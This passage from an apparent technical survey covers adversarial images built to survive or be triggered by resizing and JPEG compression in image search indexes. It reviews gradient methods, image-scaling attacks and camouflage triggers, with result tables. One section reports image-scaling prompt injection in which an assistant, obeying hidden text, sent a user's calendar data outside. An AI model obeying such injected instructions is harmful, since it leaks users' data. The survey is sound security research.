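If the image needs 60 points to enter the first ten results, only the averaged perturbation works with both crawlers. The perturbation computed for half size lowers the image's score at one-third size. Most of this conflict comes from pixels 5 and 6, where the two sizes require opposite changes. The averaged perturbation changes those pixels in the direction that suits the size at which they matter more.

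The averaged perturbation also gains less at each size than one made for that size, which gains 96. In this linear example, the attacker would need a budget of 12 instead of 8 to gain at least 96 at both sizes. The same trade-off appears in practice, although real encoders are not linear. Attacks on retrieval systems can draw random resize factors in this way.

### Getting a gradient through JPEG

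Resizing and cropping are weighted sums of pixels, so gradients pass through them easily, but JPEG's rounding blocks them. At quality 85, JPEG divides the coefficient for the block average by 5 and rounds the result, so 200, 201 and 202 all become 40, while 203 becomes 41. Between these jumps, a small change in the coefficient doesn't change the stored number, so the gradient is zero. Working backward through the encoder and JPEG multiplies by that zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero. Fardin and colleagues measured the gradient through standard JPEG at qualities 50, 75 and 90, and it was exactly zero each time.

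PGD needs a gradient to follow, so JPEG's zero gradient stops it from finding perturbations that would survive compression, but doesn't remove them. A careless experimenter could therefore mistake JPEG for a strong defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this kind of gradient "shattered", and found that seven of the nine defenses they studied from one 2018 conference relied on it or a related obstacle to the attacker's search.

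Their way around it is to run the real JPEG software forward and, on the way back, to act as if it had done nothing. With g for the compression and x̂ for the current image,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker compresses the image, computes the encoder's gradient at the compressed version, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed image. This "straight-through" gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but it is still useful because the compressed image is close to the original and the errors tend to average out over many steps. The attack often needs more steps as a result.

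Fardin and colleagues use a narrower version that skips only the rounding and differentiates the rest of JPEG properly. For brightness, this makes almost no difference, because the division before rounding and the multiplication after it cancel, as do the DCT and its inverse. The backward pass therefore carries no direct information about which frequencies JPEG discards. The attacker learns this only from the forward pass, where changes that did not survive are missing from the image the encoder receives. The gradient then keeps pushing the same pattern until its coefficient crosses a rounding boundary or the pixel changes reach the budget.

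Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had earlier replaced the rounding with a curve that has a slope almost everywhere:

$$\mathrm{round}(z) + \big(z - \mathrm{round}(z)\big)^3$$

The curve never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(z − round(z))², which is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers. The attacker therefore gets the strongest gradient for coefficients that a small change would round to a different stored value.

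This slope does vary with frequency. Block averages in a photograph are large compared with their step size, so after division they can fall anywhere between two whole numbers, and the slope averages 0.25 over that range. Coefficients for fine patterns are mostly close to zero. For example, a coefficient of 2 divided by a step of 30 is 0.067, where the slope is 0.013, about a nineteenth of that average. The attack therefore makes most of its changes to coarse patterns, without being programmed to do so.

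Shin and Song's version does not round the step sizes down to whole numbers or clip out-of-range values, both of which real JPEG software does. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich and colleagues, 2024) presented a version with smooth substitutes for these operations. Its output was closer to that of real JPEG software than the best earlier version's, by 3.47 decibels on average and by 9.51 at strong compression.

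For web images, the improvement is probably small. An example in Reich's thesis, *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (2023), compares both versions with real JPEG output. At quality 50 they scored 43.13 and 43.25 decibels, both equivalent to a typical error of about 2 levels out of 255. At quality 1, Shin and Song's version was off by about 32 levels and the newer one by about 4. Few platforms compress that heavily, so the 2017 approximation was already good enough for the settings most of them use.

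### Success against classifiers behind JPEG

Shin and Song tested their attack on a ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They gave each picture a target class and ran ten rounds within a budget of 7/255. One version ignored compression, another included JPEG at quality 25, and a third combined gradients from four copies of the classifier: one without JPEG and three with JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25. They then compressed the finished images with an ordinary JPEG encoder. The figures are success rates over all the pictures:

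| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The top row is about the best evidence for the view that compression removes perturbations. Quality 75 is a normal web setting, and it stopped about nine in ten of these targeted attacks. The bottom row shows that this protection mostly disappears when the attacker plans for compression, even with the same budget and number of rounds. Shin and Song report an improvement of up to 691 times, which refers to the rise from 0.1% to 69.1% at quality 25. The rise from 9.6% to 90.5% at quality 75 is a smaller ratio but matters more for the web.

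In the middle row, a perturbation computed for quality 25 alone nearly always failed on the uncompressed image. In another test at 9/255, perturbations made for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that quality but only 6.0% at quality 50. Rounding boundaries move when the step sizes change, so an attack optimised for one set of boundaries can fail on another. Averaging over several qualities solves this, at least for the qualities in the average. Shin and Song tested only the three settings they had optimised for, so their table doesn't show how well the attack would work at quality 60.

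Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then attacked five kinds of image processing that another team had proposed as defenses, among them JPEG and random cropping with rescaling. They used the straight-through gradient for JPEG and EOT for the cropping. The other team had reported more than 60% accuracy for its strongest defenses. Against the strongest one, the new attack reached every randomly chosen target class and reduced accuracy to 0%, using the smallest perturbation that the other team had considered. (The paper's attacks on randomized defenses belong with the question of what an index operator could do.)

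### An adaptive attack on embeddings

Both of those experiments attacked classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels. An adversarial image in a search index has to land near a particular point in the embedding space. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of adaptation for that task. They paired each of 100 ImageNet pictures with a random label and perturbed the picture within 16/255 to move its embedding toward that of the label's text. They attacked two encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP (a CLIP relative that also handles sound).

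They had the encoder compare each picture with the text of every label, and counted the attack as successful if the target label was the best match. Without JPEG, the attack succeeded for all 100 pictures on both encoders. They then put a JPEG layer in front of the encoder and repeated the attack with Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG inside the optimization.

| | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: similarity to target | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: similarity to target |
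|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, no JPEG | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Plain attack, after JPEG | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| Adapted attack, no JPEG | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| Adapted attack, after JPEG | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

The plain attack worked on every picture before JPEG compression, so its success rates afterwards, 5% and 27%, are also its survival rates. Success rates are more useful for the adapted attack, because on ImageBind it succeeded more often after compression than before, which would give a "survival" rate of 122%. Adaptation raised success after compression from 5% to 88% on one encoder and from 27% to 94% on the other.

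Ordinary pictures had an average similarity of 0.29 to their own labels in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. After JPEG compression, the plain attack fell below both averages, while the adapted attack stayed above them, at 0.40 and 0.21. In a search, an adapted image would therefore probably outrank a typical genuine match for the same query. This is an inference from averages, since nobody ranked these pictures against a gallery. A large gallery also contains genuine images that match a query much better than average.

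The paper doesn't state the JPEG quality, so the result is hard to compare with web settings. The attacker also knew the encoder and the compression, and the processing was a single JPEG step with no resizing. The experiment does establish that the drop from 100% to 5% came from the attack's design, because the same encoder behind the same compression was still highly vulnerable.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also compared each picture's embedding before and after six different changes. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for clean pictures, 0.37 for plain attacks and 0.78 for adapted ones. Adapted attacks also did better under changes that the attacker had not included. After a left-right flip, the similarity was 0.40 for plain attacks and 0.87 for adapted ones. After blurring, it was 0.21 and 0.64.

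A flip preserves every frequency, so moving energy to coarse patterns does not by itself explain the first of those gains. The adapted perturbation may depend less on exact pixel positions. The adapted attack also moved the embedding less far toward the target, so the embedding may be more stable because it retains more of the original picture's content, as the embeddings of unattacked pictures are stable. In this test, the experiment measured only how much the embeddings moved, and a stable embedding helps the attacker only if it stays close enough to the target.

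The stability defeats one possible defense, in which an operator flags images whose embeddings change sharply when the image is altered slightly. That check separates plain attacks from clean images quite well, but the adapted attacks overlap with the clean images.

### Where the adapted perturbation goes

If adaptation works as the theory predicts, the perturbation should move into frequencies that JPEG keeps. MetaCloak-JPEG, a system by Fardin and colleagues, can be used to check this directly. It adds protective perturbations to photos of faces so that someone who trains an image generator on the photos can't produce convincing fakes of the person. The perturbation has to survive a social network's compression, just as a planted search image does.

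The system combines EOT with the straight-through version of JPEG. At each of 200 steps, it averages the gradients from four random transformations. Most of these include JPEG, sometimes with a blur, flip or crop before or after. JPEG quality starts at 95, and its lower limit falls gradually to 50 over the first half of the run. Fardin and colleagues chose this schedule because heavy compression at the start made the gradients too noisy to be useful.

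The finished perturbation had most of its energy at low and middle frequencies, whereas conventional attacks have much more at high frequencies. Its structure remained visible after JPEG compression at quality 75 and at quality 50. It still used the whole budget of 8/255 and changed about 97% of the pixels.

Fardin and colleagues report a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3%, up from about 35% without adaptation. This is not a share of images. It compares the perturbation before and after compression:

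$$\text{survival} = \sqrt{\cos(\delta_{\text{before}},\delta_{\text{after}})\times\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta_{\text{after}}\|}{\|\delta_{\text{before}}\|}\right)}$$

The 91.3% survival figure is a square root, so it is higher than the product it is taken from, which is about 0.83. A perturbation that kept its direction perfectly but only a quarter of its size would score 50%. The rise from 35% to 91.3% is still large enough to support the claim that the perturbation had become much more durable.

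The evidence for any practical benefit is weak. The test used a tiny sample and never trained a generator on the protected photos, using the generator's error at removing noise as a substitute. The paper's comparison with an older method, PhotoGuard, still contains a drafting note asking for exact numbers. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the straight-through gradient from that of the random transformations. The paper describes itself as the first to make perturbations JPEG-resistant by sending gradients through compression, but Shin and Song had done this nine years earlier. It is useful here for illustrating where the perturbation's energy goes, and that part agrees with the arithmetic of JPEG's rounding.

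JPEG's designers chose small steps for coarser patterns because people see them well. A perturbation shifted to these patterns is therefore likely to be easier to notice than a fine one of the same size, even when both stay within 8/255.

### The price of adaptation

An adapted image can be less effective if it reaches the encoder unprocessed. On ImageBind, the adapted illusions succeeded for 72% of the uncompressed pictures instead of 100%, and their similarity to the target was less than half that of the plain attack. An attacker who is unsure whether a crawler will recompress the file can avoid some of this loss by including both possibilities in T. Shin and Song's combined attack included an uncompressed copy and lost only two percentage points on it, from 99.2% to 97.2%.

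Optimising through the processing can also require a larger perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues observe that the required size generally grows as the distribution of transformations widens, so an image that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling needs a larger perturbation than one that must survive rotation alone. If the processing replaced every pixel with a random value, no perturbation would work.

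Shin and Song tested several budgets and found that the budget strongly affects how well an attack survives compression. They used all four copies of the classifier in an untargeted version of their attack, where any wrong label counts. After JPEG at quality 25, the classifier was still right on 27.9% of the pictures at a budget of 1/255 and 10.6% at 3/255. Without JPEG, those figures were 9.1% and 1.0%. A very faint perturbation leaves little room to accommodate different versions of the image, but a few extra levels make the attack much more effective.

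With better search methods, attackers can probably succeed with smaller perturbations than the older figures suggest. As late as 2025, *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* argued that researchers had not sufficiently evaluated differentiable-JPEG attacks or combined them with attacks that minimise the perturbation. Its own method, which searches over compression settings, succeeded more often than earlier robust attacks for the same amount of perturbation.

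With k draws per round, EOT takes roughly k times as long as plain PGD. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used batches of 40 draws for their 3D objects, and reused up to 80% of each batch to save time. With 40 new draws per round, a run of 1,000 rounds would need 40,000 gradient computations instead of 1,000. An attacker can also use one draw per round and average over the many rounds instead.

*DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes that less computationally demanding approach. Its method perturbs photos so that AI editing tools can't carry out a user's instructions properly. It runs for 3,000 rounds, and each round randomly applies resizing, JPEG or no processing. For the JPEG gradient, it mixes one quarter of the straight-through version with three quarters of Shin and Song's. One image takes about 585 seconds on a high-end graphics card, so 1,000 images would take nearly a week.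 Much of that time goes to a model with seven billion parameters, which is far larger than a typical search encoder.

None of this makes an index safe, because the attacker does the work once per image, before uploading it, and can leave the machine running overnight. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue generally that a system is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The computing time matters mainly to someone who wants to flood an index with many different images.

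*DiE-VL* also shows that including a transformation in the optimization doesn't ensure success against it. Zhao and colleagues had a model score how well two editing tools followed instructions, from 0 to 10, on 50 tasks. For unprotected photos, both tools averaged around 9. The scores for protected photos, where lower means a more effective perturbation, were:

| Processing of the protected photo | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
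|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Shrinking to 0.7 of the size | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 2.20 | 4.34 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 2.10 | 6.52 |

Resizing did little harm to the protection with either tool, and neither did JPEG compression with the first. With the second, JPEG at quality 80 removed about three fifths of the protection, even though the optimization had included that setting. Both tools received the same perturbed photos. Zhao and colleagues had computed the perturbations on a model that both tools use to read images, without access to the rest of either tool, so compression may have removed something that only the second tool depended on. The optimization schedule may also have been too short, since its stated probabilities imply that only about 140 of the 3,000 rounds used JPEG at quality 80.

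Very strong compression also limits attackers who plan for it. *Feature Distillation* (2018) ran the straight-through attack for 100 rounds against an Inception v3 classifier behind JPEG. Accuracy on the attacked images was 0% at quality 75 and 45% at quality 10. At quality 10, the standard brightness table rounds the coefficient for a block's average to a multiple of 80. Shifting every pixel in the block by 8 levels changes that coefficient by only 64, so rounding can remove even this shift, the coarsest pattern in a block.

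The 45% figure is probably too favorable to the defender, because straight-through attacks often need more rounds to converge, and a longer run might have lowered it. Quality 10 also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 78% to 61%, a loss that *Feature Distillation* calls unacceptable.

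## The view that processing can itself produce the attack

The two previous views concern images that are already adversarial when uploaded, and differ on whether they stay that way. Some researchers instead build images that look harmless when uploaded but mislead the model once the pipeline shrinks or compresses them. A survival rate can't describe this attack because it counts only images that worked before processing. The relevant figures are the attack success rate after processing and the share of images that passed as harmless before it.

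### One picture inside another

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the image-scaling attack. One of its images shows a sheep at full size. When Baidu's image-recognition service shrank the image to fit its classifier, the smaller version showed a wolf, and the classifier correctly labeled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

This attacker needs to know only the resize method and the output size, not the encoder or its gradients. Training a more robust encoder doesn't help. Xiao and colleagues tested classifiers, but the attack should also work on image search. An encoder that receives a clear picture of a wolf after resizing will produce a wolf's embedding, and the index will store it with a link to the original photo of a sheep.

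The attack is possible because many resize programs don't use most of a photo's pixels. Suppose a program shrinks a photo from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 4 by 4 old ones. Nearest-neighbor resizing copies one pixel from each block, so it uses 50,176 of the photo's 802,816 pixels. Plain bilinear resizing blends the two nearest pixels along each axis, so it uses at most four of the 16 in each block. If the sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, that pixel gets all the weight.

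Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, turned this into a general rule. Let β be the factor by which the image shrinks and σ the width, in pixels, of the window that the program blends. The share r of pixels that affect the result is then at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The attacker can lower this share by uploading a larger file. At 1,792 pixels a side, nearest-neighbor resizing reads one pixel in 64, and plain bilinear at most four.

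A single block shows why the attack is hard to see. Suppose all 16 pixels have a value of 120 and the attacker wants the new pixel to be 40:

| Resize method | Change that produces 40 | Average of the full-size block afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | One pixel lowered to 40 | 115 |
| Plain bilinear, four equal weights | Four pixels lowered to 40 | 100 |
| Area averaging | All 16 pixels lowered to 40 | 40 |

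From a normal viewing distance, people see roughly the average of the block, 115, but nearest-neighbor resizing gives the model 40. Area averaging gives the model about the value people see, which leaves the attacker almost no way to hide a second picture.

Lowering a pixel by 80 levels far exceeds the usual budget of 8/255, but an attacker could use the same gaps for a perturbation within that budget. They could compute changes of ±8 for the 224-pixel image and write them only into the pixels that the resize program reads. Nearest-neighbor resizing would deliver those changes to the encoder at full strength, even though 15 of every 16 uploaded pixels would be untouched. Area averaging would reduce each change to half a level.

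To hide a complete picture, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the source image S that makes the shrunken result match the target picture T within a tolerance τ:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \tau$$

Each pixel in a resized image is a weighted sum of the original pixels, so computing the attack image is a standard quadratic-programming problem that doesn't involve a neural network. Common libraries resize in one direction and then the other. The attack works backward through those two steps, one column or row at a time, which keeps the computation manageable for large photos.

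Xiao and colleagues hid the same sheep image in 935 photos from 17 other categories and sent them to four commercial services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labeled every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The services didn't disclose their resize settings, so the team had first inferred them with a search that took about 150 probe images per service. That search only works if the service returns a label for each probe, which a crawler doesn't do.

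### Why smoothing helps

A resize program can close the gaps by widening its window as the image shrinks more, so that every old pixel contributes to some new one. This is called smoothing, or anti-aliasing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries, in versions from around 2019, and found that they differed even for methods with the same name. For a fourfold reduction, their findings give these window widths in pixels:

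| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Area averaging | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whether an index that uses "bilinear" resizing is exposed therefore depends partly on which library it uses. In these versions, OpenCV's bilinear method skipped three quarters of the pixels, while Pillow's windows overlapped, so changing one new pixel also disturbed its neighbors. OpenCV's bicubic method has a window of 4, which covers the whole block, but it weights the pixels unevenly and skips some of them in an eightfold reduction.

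Even with smoothing, the standard attack produced the target class in 87% of cases with Pillow's bilinear method and in all cases with its bicubic method. But the attacker had to change so much of the photo that the hidden picture was visible at full size, and the 36 participants in a user study spotted it every time with those two methods. A visible picture gives the attacker little advantage over uploading that picture directly. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the image shrank by more than a factor of five.

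Quiring and colleagues also designed attacks against the smoothing methods. For Pillow, they let the attack change two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 levels, to keep the hidden picture faint. Success fell to zero of 120 images for bilinear resizing and one of 120 for bicubic, and that one showed obvious traces. Their two attacks on area averaging always produced the target class but largely overwrote the source photo, with typical pixel errors of about 95 and 118 levels. Even when they chose the source photo that most resembled each target, the target remained visible.

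Area averaging leaves traces of the attack in the image. In the example block, the nearest-neighbor attack's single dark pixel lowers the averaged value from 120 to 115. Quiring and colleagues found that such traces no longer produced the attacker's class but sometimes still kept the classifier from finding the right one. As an alternative, they took each pixel that the resize program would read and replaced it with the median of its surroundings. This restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attack images but took extra computing time.

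### What an earlier resize does

The hidden picture depends on the exact grid of pixels that one resize step reads, so anything that disturbs the grid beforehand can ruin it. Suppose a platform first halves the 896-pixel photo by averaging, and the index then shrinks it from 448 pixels to 224 with nearest-neighbor resizing. In the example block, the first step averages the altered pixel with three untouched ones to get 100. The second step reads either that 100 or an untouched 120 next to it, so the encoder never receives the 40 that the attacker needed.

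Cropping can disrupt the attack even more. If the platform trims one column from the left and the later resize still samples every fourth pixel, the sampled columns are ones the attacker didn't alter. JPEG compression by itself is probably less of an obstacle. Lowering one pixel in 16 by 80 levels shifts a block's average coefficient by 40, well above the rounding step of 5 for that coefficient at quality 85. JPEG would still blur the edges of the altered pixels, particularly in color.

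Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the earlier processing steps can often compensate for them, since most can be written as matrices and included in the calculation. Adaptive attackers take the same approach, but it requires much more precision here because a picture hidden in the gaps of one grid has to match that grid, whereas an adaptive perturbation can work across a range of sizes.

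The attacker could instead target the platform's own resize step, whose output they can inspect, but then visitors to the platform's page would see the wolf. A scaling attack on an index stays hidden only if the resize that triggers it happens after the last copy that people look at. That resize is usually the crawler's or the encoder's. The crawler software described earlier averages over areas by default, so the encoder's preprocessing is the more likely weak point.

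### Hidden text in deployed products

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that deployed AI products were still exposed to the weakness six years after it became public. The security company hid written instructions in large images, and the text became legible when the products shrank the images for their models. The affected products included Google Assistant and several forms of Google's Gemini. In one demonstration, an assistant that could act without asking for confirmation sent a user's calendar data to an outside address.

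Trail of Bits notes that newer models are less likely to require a fixed input size, but that the software around them may still shrink large images. These products are assistants that can follow written instructions. An embedding index doesn't follow instructions, but a system that retrieves images as evidence may pass them to a model that does.

The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. It advises against relying on whichever resize method seems least vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues instead recommend area averaging wherever its blurring does no harm. Both positions have merit, because area averaging leaves no gaps between sampled pixels but does not remove content that is already coarse.

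Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, exploited coarse content of this kind. They trained an image generator to work large letters into busy textures such as foliage and woven fabric. At 512 pixels, the models tested often failed to report the text. Shrinking the image helps to reveal the message by smoothing away the texture and leaving the letters. In a test with 100 images and one open model, the attack succeeded on 68% with the standard resize, 67% with area averaging, and 69% with JPEG at quality 75 followed by area averaging.

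The effect depends on extreme shrinking. Across 300 images and four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 6.85% at 224, the input size of many search encoders. Success meant that the model missed the text at 512 pixels and reported it at the smaller size. Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't claim that people would also miss the text at 512 pixels. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher rates for scaling attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used only 20 images, and the 84.5% in its abstract matches neither the 87% nor the 91% in its results.

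### Processing as a trigger

If resizing turns a sheep into a wolf, anyone who sees the small copy can spot the attack. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that changes only the model's output. To people, the image looks like the original photo both before and after processing.

Their threat model includes a victim who screens each upload, either with a detector for adversarial images or with a classifier that checks its label. The victim then resizes or compresses the image and passes it to the target model. The attacker doesn't know the target model, the screening method, or the processing settings, and has to compute the attack on a substitute model. With y for the correct label, f_d for the screening classifier, f_t for the target and P for the processing, the finished image x′ has to satisfy

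$$f_d(x') = y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_t(P(x')) \neq y$$

The method combines two perturbations within a total budget of 16/255. The attack perturbation is mostly coarse and makes models misread the image, while the camouflage perturbation is mostly fine and counteracts the attack. Shrinking and JPEG compression discard fine detail, so they remove much of the camouflage and leave most of the attack. The first view is right about what the processing does here, but the detail it removes was keeping the image harmless.

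Zou and colleagues compute the two parts in separate stages because optimizing them together worked poorly. The first stage trains a generator network to produce attack perturbations. During training, they resize each perturbed image to a random size between 400 and 500 pixels, compress it as a JPEG at a random quality between 20 and 80, and pass it to a fixed classifier. They also add an extra copy of the photo's fine detail, so the generator has to find perturbations that still work when some fine detail remains after processing, as it inevitably does with the camouflage.

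The second stage adjusts the camouflage for each image over 100 rounds. It compares images by their features, the numbers at one of the classifier's middle layers. Before processing, the camouflaged image's features should be close to those of the clean photo and far from those of the photo with only the attack perturbation. After processing, they should match those of the attacked photo. Once the generator has trained for about 15 hours, this takes about 1.6 seconds per image.

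After processing, the attack fooled the models Zou and colleagues call robust on 96.3% of images on average, 13.5% ahead of the best earlier attack. The test set had one photo from each ImageNet class, and any wrong label counted as a success. The term "robust" is generous, since only four of the eight models in that group had adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

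The camouflage was less reliable. Before processing, adversarially trained screening classifiers correctly labeled about 84% of the images, and ordinary classifiers about 63%, so more than a third would have failed a label check by an ordinary classifier. The success and camouflage rates are separate averages, so the share of images that pass screening and then fool the target could be lower than either.

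Unlike the image-scaling attack, this one doesn't need to match a particular grid. It remained strong with area averaging, several other resizing methods and JPEG 2000. It also fooled the image-recognition services of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent more often than six other attacks did, although the attacker didn't know the services' settings.

That flexibility comes from the first stage, which optimizes over random processing much as expectation over transformation does. With only the first stage, the average success rate across a mixed group of twelve models was 92.8%, but 7.2% of the images kept their correct label before processing. With ten rounds of camouflage, those figures were 91.6% and 37.2%, and further rounds improved the camouflage but lowered the success rate more. The trigger therefore makes the attack harder to detect but slightly weaker. An attacker who faces no screening would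 do better with an ordinary adaptive attack, especially because the camouflaged image has no effect if the target neither resizes nor compresses it.

The obvious response for an index operator is to screen the processed copy instead of the upload, because processing removes much of the image's camouflage. The danger to search is uncertain, since Zou and colleagues tested only classifiers and counted any wrong label as a success. Making an image rank for a chosen query would be much harder, because its embedding would have to stay near the original before processing and move toward a particular target afterward.

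### Compression as an amplifier

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that compression makes any image easier to attack. They explain this using the classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. They sampled points around each of 100 correctly classified images and found that, as JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the average margin shrank and the classifier misclassified more of these points. A smaller perturbation should therefore be enough to change the label after compression.

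The measurements make this view plausible, but the paper's formal argument doesn't establish it. The argument assumes a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. That limit guarantees a minimum distance within which perturbations are harmless, whereas the proposition states a maximum.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. In the main example, a one-step attack left a classifier with 23.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but only 8.5% if JPEG compression came before the attack. The results table for the same classifier gives 10.0% instead of 23.4%. Another table compares the two at equal budgets, as fractions of the full pixel range:

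| Budget | Accuracy, attack on the original image | Accuracy, attack on the compressed image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The differences are at most about four percentage points and shrink as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that they widen. Their ImageNet results show much larger gaps. But when an attack follows compression, the paper's default settings double the budget for the one-step attack and give PGD a larger budget and twice as many rounds, which could account for much of the gap.

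Evans and colleagues also apply the steps in a different order from a web pipeline. They compress the image, perturb the compressed version, and pass it to the classifier with no further processing, whereas an attacker who plants an image online perturbs it before the platform compresses it. When the team tested the attacker's order, JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 45.9%, which supports the view that compression removes perturbations.

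Their setting would apply to an intruder who alters the platform's compressed copy just before encoding, or to a user who sends a perturbed query photo to a service that doesn't recompress it. It might also matter a little to the seller, whose product photo is probably a JPEG before the attack. The first compression would reduce the margin, and the platform's compression would remove part of the perturbation. Evans and colleagues tested each order separately but not this sequence, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

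## Does adaptation work when the processing is unknown?

In the experiments where adaptation worked best, the attacker knew the processing in advance. Shin and Song optimised for three JPEG qualities and tested at the same three, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked a JPEG layer they had put in front of the encoder themselves. The seller with the perturbed product photo knows much less, and can plan only for processing they can look up, guess, or measure by uploading test images.

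### What operators disclose

Developers document the open-source parts of a pipeline in detail. According to PyPI, *img2dataset* offers five resize modes and saves JPEG, WebP or PNG files. By default, it also enlarges images smaller than the target size, using the Lanczos filter. An operator could avoid compression losses by choosing PNG, but a million 256 by 256 pixel images take up at least 97.7 gigabytes as PNG, compared with 29.9 as JPEG and 23.8 as WebP, both at quality 95.

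The default settings are still a guess about how any particular collection was processed. LAION-5B's 5.8 billion images take up 240 terabytes, or about 41 kilobytes each, while a JPEG saved with the defaults takes about 30. Captions and other metadata account for some of the difference, but whoever downloaded the collection may well have used other settings.

Encoders also differ in how they resize and crop images. Hugging Face's *clip-vit-base-patch32 / preprocessor_config.json*, which holds the settings for the common ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, specifies the same bicubic resize and central crop as OpenCLIP's defaults. Hugging Face's *preprocessor config* for another encoder of this type specifies a bilinear filter instead. A copy of OpenCLIP's code on Hugging Face has an option that fits the longest side into the square and pads the rest. With that option, the seller's photo of 1600 by 1200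 pixels would shrink to 224 by 168 instead of 299 by 224, and each new pixel would replace about 51 old ones instead of 29. An attacker can list these cases and use expectation over transformation to sample from all of them while optimising.

Search companies disclose much less. Google lists seven formats that its image search supports for files named in the "src" attribute of a web page's image tag. In Google's example, the page offers browsers a WebP version and puts a PNG in that attribute as the fallback, so a visitor may see a different file from the one the search engine reads.

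Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* explains that Bing's crawler reports what it finds and that algorithms then select which images enter the index. Bing's thumbnails are better documented. Microsoft's *Resize and crop thumbnails* tells developers how to request them at different sizes, and one sample URL specifies 110 by 110 pixels and what looks like a quality setting of 80. But users see these thumbnails in the results, and the encoder may receive something else. An attacker still doesn't know the size, format or quality of the encoder's copy, which resizing filter was used, or whether the copy was made from the original file or a stored thumbnail.

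Choosing the host removes part of this uncertainty. Someone with their own website, unlike a marketplace seller, can put a PNG in the "src" attribute so that no platform recompresses the image before the crawler fetches it. Even then, a recompressed copy elsewhere might replace the attacker's PNG. Google (2012) warned site owners who kept an image on several hostnames that its algorithms might choose a canonical copy other than the one the owner preferred, though this advice is old and Google may no longer work this way.

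Image hosts may also change the file format. When Google Search added support for AVIF, a newer format based on video compression, Mueller (2024) named WordPress, Joomla and Cloudflare among the services that already supported it, though this doesn't mean they convert every upload. If a host does convert an image, an attacker who optimised for JPEG has planned for the wrong blocks and rounding steps.

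### A wrong guess about JPEG quality

Even when the format is JPEG, a perturbation can depend heavily on the exact quality. Suppose the coefficient for a block's average brightness is 110, and the attacker raises it by 2 because that pushes it over a rounding boundary at quality 80. The standard step sizes for this coefficient are 10 at quality 70, 6 at quality 80 and 3 at quality 90. On reopening the file, the coefficient is:

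| | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 110 | 110 | 108 | 111 |
| Raised by 2, to 112 | 110 | 114 | 111 |
| Raised by 8, to 118 | 120 | 120 | 117 |

At quality 80, rounding turns a change of 2 into a change of 6. At the other two qualities the change disappears, even though quality 90 compresses the image less than quality 80. A change of 8 survives at all three, so an attacker who doesn't know the quality can compensate with a larger perturbation.

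Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos measured this effect for *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer instead of using up a fixed budget. They then added a differentiable JPEG at one fixed quality, evidently 80, and finally a search for the right quality. The success rates after compression, with full access to the classifier, were:

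| Attack | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 | Average distortion |
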